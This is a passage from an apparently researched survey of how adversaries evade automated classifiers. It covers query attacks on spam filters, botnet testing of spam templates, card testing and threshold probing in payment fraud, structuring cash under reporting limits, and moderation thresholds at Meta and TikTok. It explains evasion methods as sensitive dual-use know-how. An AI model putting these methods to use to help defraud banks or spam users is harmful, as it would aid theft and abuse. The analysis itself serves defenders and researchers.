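Linear filters, such as naive Bayes and maximum entropy, are much weaker. Lowd and Meek proved that if the features can take any numerical value, and each unit of change has a fixed cost, the attacker can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest cost, for any ε above zero. The proof works because the lowest-cost evasion changes only one feature. Suppose an item is 6 points over the threshold. Changing feature A removes 2 points per unit at a cost of 1, and changing feature B removes 3 points per unit at a cost of 2. Using A alone costs 3, using B alone costs 4, and any mixture costs something in between. The attacker therefore only needs to find the feature that removes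 the most points per unit of cost.

The attacker finds a borderline pair, moves to a point at a known distance from the threshold, and changes one feature at a time until the verdict flips. The smaller the change needed, the larger the feature's weight. The attacker can measure this change precisely with few probes by doubling it until the verdict flips, then repeatedly halving the interval that contains the flip. The theorem assumes that a feature can change without limit, but a real feature may reach its limit before the verdict flips. A payment, for example, can't be smaller than zero.

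Yes/no features, such as whether a word is present, make the filter itself much harder to learn. A word with a tiny weight affects the verdict only if some combination of other words brings the total almost exactly to the threshold. Deciding whether such a combination exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Even so, if all changes count equally, the attacker can always evade the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

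The method starts with a message that passes the filter and lists the changes that separate it from the ideal spam. It undoes any change, or replaces any two with a single new one, if the message would still pass. It stops when it can do neither.

To see why this works, suppose the ideal spam has to lose 6 points and the current version does so with five changes. If all five are necessary, any four of them remove less than 6 points, so when those four are split into two pairs, at least one pair removes less than 3. Suppose two entirely different changes would also get the spam through. Together they remove at least 6 points, so one of them removes at least 3. Replacing the pair that removes less than 3 with that single change gives a passing message with four changes. The method therefore can't stop at five changes when two would be enough. The full proof extends this to any message with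 more than twice the minimum number of changes, including cases where the two sets of changes overlap.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory beyond linear filters to filters for which either the blocked items or the passing items form a *convex* set. In a convex set, everything on a straight line between two members is also a member. An example is an anomaly detector that blocks everything outside a sphere of normal traffic.

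When the set of blocked items is convex, the attacker picks a size of change and applies all of it to one feature at a time, in each direction. If the filter blocks every one of these items, convexity guarantees that it also blocks every other item whose total change is that size or smaller. If one passes, the smallest change that gets through is no larger than that size. Either result narrows the range for the smallest change, and the attacker never has to estimate the filter's weights. With 100 features, and a smallest change known to lie between 1 and 16, getting within 10% of it takes at most 1,000 probes.

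Nelson and colleagues also found that when the blocked set is convex, no method can guarantee a near-optimal item in the worst case with fewer probes than there are features. If the attacker wants to minimize the straight-line distance from the ideal item, rather than the sum of the separate changes, the number of probes needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The sum seems the more natural measure for email, where each altered word separately weakens the sales pitch.

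### The experiment on spam

Lowd and Meek tested a faster version of the yes/no method on the same kinds of filter, also trained on the Hotmail messages. The attacker tried to disguise spam with as few word changes as possible. They ran the method 1,000 times for each filter with each of three word lists, and compared each result with the smallest number of changes that would have worked, which they could calculate because they knew the filters' weights.

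| Filter and word list | Median changes | Median ratio to minimum | Median probes | Most probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes, 1,000 common words | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes, 1,000 random words | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy, 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
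| Maximum entropy, 1,000 common words | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Maximum entropy, 1,000 random words | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

In the worst completed run, the attack made 1.5 times the minimum number of changes, below the guaranteed limit of twice the minimum. Using 1,000 random words instead of the full dictionary cut the median number of probes by more than 90%, and added eight changes against naive Bayes and two against maximum entropy. The filters had almost 290,000 features, so an attacker can do well knowing a tiny fraction of them.

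These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker failed to find a borderline pair. The experiment allowed changes only to words in the body of the email, and in these runs other features decided the verdict. Lowd and Meek thought that editing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages would probably solve the problem, but they didn't report testing this.

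### Obstacles outside the laboratory

The theory assumes that the attacker can see every verdict. Graham-Cumming regarded this as the weak point of active attacks, because an operator can defeat them by cutting off feedback from web bugs, bounce messages and mail server error codes. Some operators still reveal their verdicts. In *The Underground Economy of Spam*, Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues studied the records of Cutwail, a large network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and found that 3.5% of mail servers notified the sender that they had flagged the content as spam.

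Cutting off this feedback does little to protect a public email provider, because a spammer can open an account there and check whether test messages reach the inbox. Legitimate companies sell this kind of testing as a service. According to Mailgun's *Inbox Placement*, providers tell senders whether they accepted a message but not which folder it went to. Mailgun therefore keeps "seed" mailboxes with each provider, sends the customer's test email to them and reports where it landed. A seed mailbox is less useful against a personal filter like Paul Graham's, which is trained on its owner's mail, or against a company's filter if the spammer has no mailbox there.

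Returning only the label, without the score, does not stop these attacks either. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) shows how much easier a model is to copy when it returns confidence scores, but also covers attacks that need only labels. Lowd and Meek's attack is one, though it works only on linear models with two classes. For other models, the 2016 paper proposes querying the model with inputs near its decision boundary and training a copy on the answers.

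An attacker must also turn a list of desired features into a real email. Nelson and colleagues say this is generally difficult, and that the attacker may know only some of the features and see only some of the filter's answers, or noisy ones. The result can also depend on the sender's reputation, so the same text may pass from one address and fail from another.

The filter also has to stay the same while the attacker probes it. At one probe a second, Best-N's 62,000 probes against naive Bayes would take about 17 hours, though the attacker can send many at once. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge of a filter would still help the attacker after the filter is retrained.

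The assumption that probes are free is perhaps the least realistic, particularly for probes that the filter blocks. A platform may ignore a thousand harmless uploads but suspend an account after a few bad ones. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore measure the cost of an attack as

cost = *Q*<sub>total</sub> × *c*<sub>0</sub> + *Q*<sub>flagged</sub> × *c*<sub>flagged</sub>

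where *Q*<sub>total</sub> is the number of probes, *Q*<sub>flagged</sub> is the number that the filter flags, *c*<sub>0</sub> is the small cost of any probe and *c*<sub>flagged</sub> is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one. They examined earlier attacks on image classifiers that, like Lowd and Meek's, use only the verdict. The classifier flagged between 50% and 84% of the probes.

Attackers can reduce the share of probes that the filter flags by starting with content that passes and moving toward the threshold. On a scale of 1,000 steps, repeated halving finds the threshold in about 10 probes, and the filter flags about half of them. Moving up one step at a time from the passing end may take hundreds of probes, but the filter flags only the last.

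Debenedetti and colleagues tried this on a commercial detector of sexual images. The original attack used 225 probes, 172 of which were flagged, while the stealthier one used 311, with 79 flagged. The detector carried no penalty for flagged probes, so they applied Facebook's policy of restricting an account after seven violations and estimated that the original attack would use up 25 accounts and the stealthier one 12. The approach worked less well when image change was measured by straight-line distance. In that case, their stealthiest attack reduced flagged probes by less than half but needed at least several hundred times as many probes in total.

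By this standard First-N is a clumsy attack. It keeps adding words to a message the filter already blocks, so every useless word produces another blocked message. A spammer with a botnet can spread these probes across many addresses. The Cutwail botnet had about 121,000 addresses online on an average day, enough to send 62,000 probes with no address sending more than one. The probes would still all arrive at a few test mailboxes, where the provider could notice them.

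### When 60,000 probes pay

Lowd and Meek judged how many probes were reasonable by the size of the campaign. They considered 100,000 probes reasonable for a word list that would get 10 million emails past a filter, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

Sending a million emails cost between $100 and $500 on the underground forum that Stone-Gross and colleagues examined. If a probe costs the same as any other spam message, the 62,000 probes for Best-N would cost between $6 and $31, and the 3,083 for First-N at most $1.54. Checking the results and replacing blocked accounts would add to this.

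First-N and Best-N both get half of the blocked spam through. Against naive Bayes, Best-N needs only 29 words of padding instead of 59, but it takes 59,000 more probes to find them. Over 10 million recipients, that is about 0.006 extra emails per recipient, or 0.6% of the sending bill. The extra probes are worthwhile if removing 30 words of irrelevant text improves the response to the advert even slightly. Over 1,000 recipients, they add 59 emails per recipient, and a bulk advertiser would do better to keep the longer padding.

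This reasoning applies less well to a criminal who wants to break into one company with 1,000 mailboxes. That person can easily afford $31. The main obstacles are access and secrecy, since the company might notice tens of thousands of strange emails. But if the company uses a filter that anyone can install, the attacker can test a private copy for free without the company noticing.

### How spammers test their mail

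In 2010, Stone-Gross and colleagues obtained 16 of the Cutwail botnet's servers and found that every control server ran its own copy of SpamAssassin. The system automatically ran each customer's spam template through the filter, and the customer could adjust it until it passed. This is strong evidence because it comes from the operators' own machines, though a message that passes SpamAssassin may still fail at a large provider. On one forum, addresses at Gmail, Hotmail and Yahoo sold for about half the price of others, which the researchers attributed to those providers' better filters.

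Spammers also seem to have tested live filters. For *Spamcraft*, Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues spent most of a year, from November 2007, collecting the instructions that another botnet, Storm, sent to its machines. Of the 188 campaigns they identified, nine went to at least ten times fewer addresses than the rest. The researchers believed these were short tests of whether the spam got past filters. The small campaigns shared a channel that Storm used for nothing else, which supports this reading. However, one of the small mailings, a German stock scam sent to 463 addresses, looked more like a mistake.

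More recently, Varonis' *SpamGPT* (2025) describes a $5,000 toolkit, sold on underground forums, that automates the whole process. The toolkit sends test emails to mailboxes the spammer controls, logs in and checks whether they reached the inbox or the spam folder. The spammer can then change the text or switch mail servers before starting the campaign. Varonis sells security products, and its account relies on the toolkit's advertising and screenshots, so it shows that the feature is for sale but not how well it works, and the sellers' promise of guaranteed inbox delivery shouldn't be trusted.

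In these accounts, the spammers tested whole messages, changed whatever seemed to be wrong and tried again. None of the accounts describes a spammer testing a dictionary one word at a time. Any version that passed would do, so the spammers had little need for a near-optimal one. SpamGPT also includes an AI assistant that writes phishing emails and suggests improvements, so its users can probably get a new version to test more easily than they could compile a list of good words.

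## Payment fraud: probing risk scores and staying under fixed limits

A spammer can send tens of thousands of test messages for a few dollars, but testing a payment filter requires attempting payments, and each attempt needs a working card or bank account that the bank may then block. But some payment limits are fixed and published, so fraudsters can stay under them without testing.

### How a score becomes a decision

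When a customer pays online, the merchant's payment company and the bank that issued the card can each score the payment for fraud risk. A low score usually leads to approval and a high one to a decline. If the score falls in between, the bank can *challenge* the payment by asking for extra proof of identity, such as a code from the customer's phone. A challenge is a form of escalation in which the customer does most of the work. It stops a thief who has only the card number, but it also delays honest customers by half a minute and leads some to give up on the purchase.

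EU law requires a challenge by default for electronic payments, which it calls *strong customer authentication*. Customers must prove their identity with two of three things: something they know (a password), something they have (a phone) or something they are (a fingerprint).

Passing an authentication challenge shows that the right person is paying, but not that the person is paying willingly. A victim who believes a fraudster's story will pass it for them. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, provides the main official figures for Europe. Fraudsters who tricked the payer into sending the money accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier.

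Customers also bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent transfers, which gives banks less reason to block them. The average fraudulent transfer was €2,155. Suppose wrongly blocking a transfer costs the bank €20. By the cost rule, a bank that bore the whole loss should block any transfer with more than a 0.9% chance of being fraudulent. A bank that bears only 15% of the loss would set its threshold at 5.8%.

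### What the fraudster controls

A payment's score also depends on the customer's earlier payments. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) explains that a bank combines each payment with the earlier ones to calculate *aggregated features*, such as the number of payments in the past day and the difference between the payment's amount and the customer's average.

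Suppose a customer makes about four transfers a month, averaging €200. A thief takes over the account and decides to send €2,500. The fraud model receives a payment that is €2,300 above the customer's average and goes to a new recipient. The thief can reduce the gap by sending less, but can't change the average. The recipient has to be new because the thief needs an account they can empty. A second transfer will probably look more suspicious than the first, because the first already counts toward the day's total.

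A spammer can add almost any word to an email, but many combinations of payment features are impossible. An attack that adjusted each feature separately might produce a €2,500 payment on a day when the customer's payments total €300.

A fraudster with a stolen card can also choose the merchant, but some filters use the merchant's history too. A fraudster who picks a quiet online shop may not know that it has just had a run of disputed payments.

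### Testing cards and testing thresholds

Fraudsters use *card testing* to find out whether a stolen card works. They attempt a small purchase or a zero-dollar authorization, and approval shows that the card is active. According to Stripe's *What is card testing fraud?*, they often choose sites that handle many small payments, such as donation pages, where one more attracts little attention. They can then sell the card at a higher price or use it for a larger purchase, often months later and at a different merchant.

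A tester can also learn from a decline. If the reason given is a wrong expiry date, the card number is valid. Suppose the tester has a valid number but doesn't know the three-digit security code or the expiry date, which could be any of 60 months. If every mistake produces the same response, the tester may have to try up to 60,000 combinations. If the response distinguishes a wrong date from a wrong code, the tester needs at most 60 attempts to find the date and another 1,000 to find the code. Withholding feedback therefore helps here, as it does against spammers, but it also keeps honest customers from learning that they mistyped a date.

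Card testing is common and well documented. Baisden (2026), in *How card testing can reveal emerging fraud and cyber risks*, reports that a Mastercard service has identified more than 5 million test transactions on cards from 192 countries. Mastercard has a commercial interest in this figure because it sells the service, but card testing does leave clear traces, such as a surge of declines for wrong expiry dates in the middle of a billing cycle.

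A fraudster who probes a risk threshold already has working cards and wants to know which payments the filter allows, for example whether it blocks €400 at an electronics shop but allows €250. An approved $1 test reveals almost nothing about this, and a decline for a wrong expiry date reveals nothing.

There is much less evidence that fraudsters probe thresholds systematically. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) describes how smart fraudsters may compromise several cards and use them up to learn which payments a model considers genuine. It adds that real attempts are much more sophisticated, but gives no figures. A later paper by some of the same researchers cites contrary evidence from an earlier finding that most fraudsters seem to ignore the cardholder's past behaviour when they first use a stolen card.

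Fraudsters do learn from declines less systematically, for example by switching to smaller payments after large ones attract attention. Systematic probing would be hard to recognise from outside, because a fraudster who tries different amounts on different cards looks much like several fraudsters with different habits. The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that systematic probing doesn't happen.

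### Practising on a copy of the filter

Carminati and colleagues tested an attack in which the attacker trains a substitute filter on other banking data, tries each fraudulent transfer on it, and sends only the ones that pass, so there is no need to probe the bank. This resembles a spammer testing templates on a private copy of SpamAssassin, except that the fraudster has to build the copy.

The researchers had two sets of real transfers from the same banking group, about 549,000 from 2012 and 2013 and about 471,000 from late 2014 and early 2015. The bank had removed known frauds, so the researchers worked with its experts to create artificial ones, which made up about 1% of the data. They trained six fraud detectors on the later set's transfers from October to January, then ran their attacks in the February data. Each detector flagged the riskiest 1% of transfers, roughly the share that the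 bank's staff could inspect.

The researchers assumed that the attacker had infected the victim's device and could read a month of past transfers and send new ones. The attacker could choose only the amount and time of each new transfer. The researchers tried three plans for taking each victim's money: 20 transfers of €2,500, 10 of €10,000 or 5 of €15,000.

The candidate times for a fraudulent transfer were just after one of the victim's own payments, or just after that payment had dropped out of a period over which the bank might total activity. The second option exploits the end of the counting period as another threshold. If the victim paid a bill at noon on Monday and the transfer was made just after noon on Tuesday, the two would not count toward the same 24-hour total.

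The researchers compared attackers with four levels of knowledge. The first had the older dataset and knew nothing about the detector. The second had the bank's training data. The third had only the older data but knew how the bank calculated its features. The fourth knew everything, including the trained model. The table leaves out the second attacker, and the ranges cover the three plans.

| Detector | Transfers missed, least knowledge | Transfers missed, features known | Transfers missed, everything known | Victims with a detected transfer, least knowledge |
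|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 60–63% | 52–65% | 100% | 68–93% |
| Neural network | 85–89% | 85–93% | 100% | 22–44% |
| XGBoost | 80–87% | 73–93% | 100% | 26–69% |
| Logistic regression | 98–100% | 100% | 100% | 0–5% |
| Active learning | 54–84% | 64–90% | 100% | 36–100% |
| Banksealer | 75–95% | not tested | 100% | 6–26% |

A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, and XGBoost also combines trees but trains them in sequence. The active learning system combines a random forest with anomaly detection and analyst feedback. The bank itself used Banksealer.

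Carminati and colleagues give the evasion rate as 60% to 100%, though the lowest individual result was 45%, for the second attacker against the active learning system. They conclude that extra knowledge helped little unless it was complete. For example, knowing the features made no consistent difference against the random forest. The comparison isn't exact, because the substitute filters also differed in how many transfers they let the attacker send.

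The last case reaches 100% by design, because an attacker with an exact copy of the filter can send only the transfers that are certain to pass. Against the random forest, this meant sending 31% to 39% of the planned transfers. With the €15,000 plan, the fully informed attacker stole €7.7 million, slightly less than the €8.1 million the least informed one stole. The advantage of full knowledge was that the bank detected none of the fraud.

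The last column shows a thief's risk better than the share of missed transfers does. With the €2,500 plan, the random forest missed 63% of the least informed attacker's transfers but detected at least one from 93% of victims. The attacker sent about 12 transfers per victim. If each had an independent 63% chance of passing, all 12 would pass for fewer than 1 in 200 victims. But 7% of victims had no detected transfer, probably because the filter protected some customers worse than others and some had fewer fraudulent transfers.

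In *FRAUDability*, Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues (2023) tested whether some customers are easier to defraud, using more than three million purchases from a real online shopping platform. They trained a model to predict, from a customer's past activity, how poorly a fraud detector would protect that customer. Choosing victims this way raised the success rate of fraudulent purchases by 58% when the purchases were random, and by 19% when they were already tailored to get past the detector. An operator could use the same predictions to set a lower threshold for poorly protected customers, but would then challenge more of their honest purchases.

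The bank experiment probably overstates the danger in some respects. The attacker needs malware on each victim's device and a large set of bank records, which banks guard closely. Both datasets came from the same bank, so the experiment didn't test whether a substitute model trained on one bank's customers would work against another bank. Five years later, *Foe for Fraud* (2025) still described this kind of transfer between models as unvalidated for financial services.

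Banksealer's settings may partly explain its poor result. The researchers tuned the other five systems but left Banksealer on the bank's own settings, which mainly flagged foreign payments as suspicious. *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) had earlier found that Banksealer could detect up to 80% of disguised frauds with a false positive rate below 10%. That test used different attacks and different thresholds. A bank with staff to inspect 1% of transfers could not use a setting that flagged anything close to 10% of the legitimate ones.

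### When every probe is a fraud

A thief with a stolen card usually has no malware on the victim's phone and no bank records. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack for this situation, in which the thief can learn about the filter only by attempting real frauds. The thief keeps the money if a payment passes, but the bank may block the card if it fails.

Testing a new kind of purchase is more worthwhile for a fraudster with more cards. Suppose a fraudster has 100 cards and a kind of purchase that passes 60% of the time, so they can expect 60 successes. If they first try a new kind on 20 cards and it never works, they should get 48 successes by using the old kind on the other 80. If the new kind works 90% of the time and they switch to it, they should get 90. The trial therefore risks 12 successes for a possible gain of 30. With only 30 cards, the same trial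 still risks 12 but can gain only 9.

In payment fraud, a flagged probe is very expensive under the cost formula from Debenedetti and colleagues, because the fraudster loses the card and the money it could have yielded. An accepted probe makes a profit.

FRAUD-RLA uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. For each card, the program receives any fixed features the fraudster can know, sets the features the fraudster controls, such as the amount, and submits the payment. It receives a reward of 1 if the payment passes and 0 if it doesn't, then adjusts its choices for the next card. It has no access to the cardholder's history or the filter's score.

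Lunghi and colleagues compared it with *mimicry*, in which the attacker copies typical values from a sample of genuine payments, much like choosing good words from a list to pass a spam filter. They tested both attacks against a random forest and a neural network, each combined with a rule that rejected extreme values. The table shows results on simulated card payments, with success rates averaged over all attempts so far, including the early failures.

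| Detector and attacker's control | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, all features controlled | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Random forest, card and merchant history unknown | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Neural network, all features controlled | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Neural network, card and merchant history unknown | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

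The rows with unknown history are closer to real card fraud. In those rows, the random forest blocked about three quarters of the payments even after thousands of attempts, while the neural network let almost all of them through. Yet the two caught 82% and 81% of ordinary fraud. As with the two spam filters that Lowd and Meek compared, accuracy on ordinary traffic was a poor predictor of resistance to attack.

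The history features were a strong defence against mimicry, whose success rate against the random forest fell from 86% to 26% when the attacker could no longer control those features. They didn't protect the neural network from an attacker who learned by trial and error, perhaps because certain values of the controllable features were enough to get a payment past that network whatever the card's history. Lunghi and colleagues are now studying filters that prioritise features the attacker can't control or doesn't know.

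In the first row, 255 of the first 300 attempts failed. If the bank blocks the card after each failure, the attacker loses 255 cards while learning and gets 45 successful payments. The averages also imply that 88% of attempts passed between the 1,001st and the 4,000th, so the attack eventually works well, but only for someone who can absorb the early losses. A spammer, by comparison, could send 4,000 probes for at most $2 at bulk-mail prices.

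The random forest did worse in a second test, which used real European card payments from 2013. When the attacker controlled a quarter of the features and half were unknown, 64% of the first 4,000 attempts passed, compared with 34% for mimicry. But the dataset's features are anonymized, so the researchers chose at random which ones the attacker could control, and may have included some that no real fraudster could change.

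In both tests, the attacker always got an immediate answer, and the filter stayed unchanged for 4,000 frauds. Lunghi and colleagues say that FRAUD-RLA is not ready for use against real systems, partly because a bank may limit how often such payments can occur before it raises an alarm.

### Splitting cash under a reporting limit

A limit written in law is public, so nobody has to probe to find it. US banks must report cash deposits and withdrawals of more than $10,000 to the government. Someone with $27,000 in cash can avoid triggering a report on any single deposit by depositing $9,000 on each of three days. This is called *structuring*. A bank must add up the cash deposits it knows one person made on the same business day, so making all three deposits in one afternoon would still trigger a report.

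Federal law makes structuring a crime in itself if the purpose is to avoid the report, even when the money is legal and the depositor owes no tax on it. The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison.

The difficult part is proving purpose. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Waldemar Ratzlaf, a gambler who owed a casino $160,000. After the casino told him it would have to report a large cash payment, he went from bank to bank buying cheques for less than $10,000 each. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later that year, but prosecutors still have to show that the person meant to avoid a report.

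A restaurant that takes about $9,000 in cash each day and deposits it every evening produces nearly the same records as someone structuring a large sum. A change in behaviour is better evidence than the amounts alone, which can't distinguish the two. For example, a customer who has always deposited $15,000 a week might switch to two deposits of $7,500 after a bank clerk mentions the report.

### Exemptions from identity checks

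EU payment rules also contain published limits below which a bank or payment company may skip strong customer authentication. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) allows this for remote payments, such as online purchases, of up to €30, provided that the payments made since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. The provider can use either test.

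A limit of five payments is better at stopping card testing than a €100 limit on total spending. Someone testing a card with €1 payments would reach the five-payment limit after spending €5, but could make about a hundred payments before reaching the €100 limit. The spending limit is better at limiting theft, because a thief who makes €30 purchases reaches it after a few payments and would reach the five-payment limit soon afterwards.

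A separate exemption covers payments that the provider scores as low-risk, up to a maximum amount that depends on the provider's overall fraud rate. For cards, a provider can exempt payments of up to €100 if its fraud rate is no higher than 0.13%, and up to €500 if the rate is no higher than 0.01%. Fraudsters who exploit the exemption can push up the fraud rate until the provider has to lower the limit. The provider is also liable for unauthorised payments that it exempts, so it has a reason to be careful.

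Fraud on the payment types that the EBA and ECB cover came to €4.2 billion in the European Economic Area in 2024, up 17% from 2023 but only about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Cards accounted for €1.3 billion of this, in about 17 million payments. In Ireland, losses rose by more than a quarter in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026).

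In announcing the European figures, the EBA (2025) warned that new types of fraud often target exempted payments. It suggests the same in the full report, noting that fraud rates for most exempted remote card payments were above the 0.033% by value for all card payments. But that average includes purchases in shops, where fraud is rare. The rate for all remote card payments was 0.091%. The rate was slightly higher under the low-value exemption, at 0.10% to 0.11%, and about the same or slightly lower under the low-risk exemption, at 0.08% to 0.09%.

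The published rates don't establish whether fraudsters aim for the exemptions. Providers apply the low-risk exemption to the payments they consider safest, so if the fraud rate on those payments is only average, fraudsters may be good at looking safe. Or authentication may prevent so much fraud on riskier payments that their rate falls to about the same level.

Contactless payments in shops have a similar exemption, up to €50, again with a limit on the running total or number of payments. Their fraud rate rounded to 0.00%, so a published limit doesn't attract much fraud by itself. A thief generally needs the physical card to make a contactless payment, but can buy card numbers in bulk to use online.

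### Measuring clustering below a limit

If people adjust their payments to stay under a limit, there should be more payments than expected just below it and fewer than expected just above. Economists call the excess *bunching* and have mostly used it to study taxes, where people may report incomes just below the point where a higher rate begins.

To measure how many extra payments fall just below a limit, an analyst counts payments in narrow ranges, such as one euro wide. The analyst then fits a smooth curve to the counts away from the limit and uses it to estimate how many payments would fall near the limit if there were no limit. Suppose the limit is €30 and the curve predicts 1,000 payments between €28 and €30, but there are 1,600. The excess is 600, or 60%. If the curve also predicts 900 payments between €30 and €32, but there are only 500, then about 400 of the extra payments may have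 moved down from just above the limit. The other 200 may be pieces of larger payments that someone split.

Pricing habits complicate this, because shops often charge €29.99 whether or not there is a limit at €30. The analyst can check for the same pattern at €20 and €40, where no rule changes. If payments just below those amounts are also above the curve, by 45%, pricing would explain all but about 15 percentage points of the excess at €30. Data from before the limit existed would be an even better comparison.

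Even a clear excess of payments just under €30 doesn't prove fraud. An honest shop might keep its prices under €30 so that its customers can skip the identity check. An analyst would need to measure the bunching separately for payments that turned out to be fraudulent and for legitimate ones.

The European figures aren't detailed enough for this, but they include average amounts. The average fraudulent card payment in 2024 was €76, about twice the average for all card payments and well above both the €30 and the €50 limits. The EBA and ECB nevertheless suggest that low amounts in card fraud may reflect attempts to avoid detection or authentication. The average doesn't rule this out, because nine payments of €25 and one of €535 also average €76. A fraudster who tests several cards and then makes one large purchase would produce roughly this pattern. Only the full distribution of amounts could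 show whether it is common.

### Adding up across payments

A threshold for single payments assesses ten purchases of €25 separately, as ten small risks. Totals and counts can reveal that they are one €250 purchase split up, or one person testing a batch of cards. Fraudsters can respond by spreading the payments over more cards or accounts, so whether a limit catches them depends on which payments the operator groups together. Stripe recommends limiting the number and total value of payments per card, and lists several warning signs that appear only across payments, such as many cards used from one device.

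| What the operator adds up | What this can catch | How a fraudster can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Payments on each card | repeated small purchases | use more cards |
| Different cards on each device or internet address | one person testing a batch | use more devices or addresses |
| Declines at each merchant | a batch tested at one shop | spread the tests over many shops |
| Money received by each account | stolen money collected in one place | recruit more account holders |

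Suppose a tester tries 1,000 stolen card numbers once each, so a limit on attempts per card catches none of them. If all the tests go through one shop that normally has ten declines a day, and 600 fail, the shop will notice. If the tester spreads them over 500 shops, each gets two tests and about one extra decline, which nobody at the shop would notice. A card network or a large payment company can still see all 1,000, which is one reason the best evidence on card testing comes from companies such as Mastercard and Stripe.

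It isn't always obvious which payments count towards the same limit. One bank asked the EBA whether the low-value limits apply to an account as a whole or separately to each authorised user, and whether card payments and transfers are counted together. If each of three cards on an account has its own €100 allowance, a thief who has all three can take about €300 before the first identity check.

Counting payments across a wider group also catches more honest people. Hundreds of students may pay from the same university internet address, and a limit strict enough to stop a card tester there could block their purchases at the start of term. Instead of declining those payments, the operator can issue a challenge that most students would pass and most card testers would fail.

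Limits on running totals are useful even when fraudsters know about them, because avoiding them means spreading payments across more cards or people. If the only limit is €30 per payment, a thief could take €10,000 from one well-funded card in 334 purchases without an identity check. If there is also a limit of €100 on the running total, the same theft takes about 100 cards. Someone structuring $90,000 in cash can use ten people at ten banks that can't see each other's deposits, but then has to trust each person with $9,000.

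## How users evade content-moderation classifiers

When a moderation filter blocks a comment, the user usually loses only that comment and can reword it and post again within seconds, whereas a fraudster whose test payment fails may lose the use of the card. The people who reword and repost include scammers and people making threats, but also people who have broken no rule and want others to see what they wrote.

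### From score to penalty

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) reports that Facebook's classifier for violence and incitement scores each comment from 0 to 1. Above one threshold, Facebook hides the comment unless readers choose to view all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deletes the comment and warns the author, who also can't post for a day if they have recently broken the rules. The score doesn't decide every case, because users can report a comment that scored low and other systems can exempt one that scored high.

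TikTok scans videos before they go online and publishes those in which it finds no violation. If the scan finds a possible violation, TikTok removes the video automatically when confidence is high and otherwise sends it to human moderators, according to its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026). Automatic removal is for clear-cut violations such as nudity. TikTok also keeps some videos that may not suit a broad audience out of the For You feed, its stream of recommended videos, and makes some videos harder to find in search. A video can therefore lose much of its audience without breaking any rule that would get it removed.

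Even after a video passes the first scan, TikTok may send it to moderators for another check if it gets many views. A bad video that gets past the classifier is therefore less likely to be caught if its audience is small.

TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). For the previous six months, TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions were correct, as quoted by Social Media Today. If the other 2.4% were wrong and the rate stayed the same, about 2.3 million of the automatic removals in the first half of 2026 were mistakes.

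### Thresholds at Meta

Platforms seldom publish their thresholds, and several of the known ones come from leaks. After the Hamas attack on Israel on October 7, 2023, Meta made its filters for hostile Instagram comments stricter by lowering the threshold from 80% to 40% across the region, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories alone. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (The Wall Street Journal, 2023) reported the changes, and Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* gives the Journal's figures.

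A Meta spokesperson told the Journal that more Palestinian comments broke the rules, so the company had to lower the threshold to get the same results as elsewhere. That explanation is incomplete, because a calibrated score would already be higher for comments more likely to break the rules. A weak classifier may explain the lower threshold better. An audit commissioned by Meta found that its Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, according to The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023). Lowering a weak classifier's threshold catches more of the violations it was missing, but also hides many harmless comments.

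Meta also lowered its thresholds for removing posts from Israel and Gaza. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined a video that appeared to show the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. Meta had removed the video and rejected the user's appeal based on classifier scores, with no person involved in either decision. It later restored the video behind a warning screen. The Board noted in its full decision that by December 11, more than two months after the October 7 attack, Meta had not returned the thresholds to their earlier levels.

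Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announcing in January 2025 that the company's filters would need much higher confidence to take content down. The filters would look for illegal and severe violations, and Meta would act on milder ones only after somebody reported the post. Someone who posts mild abuse therefore no longer has to fool a classifier, as long as nobody reports the post.

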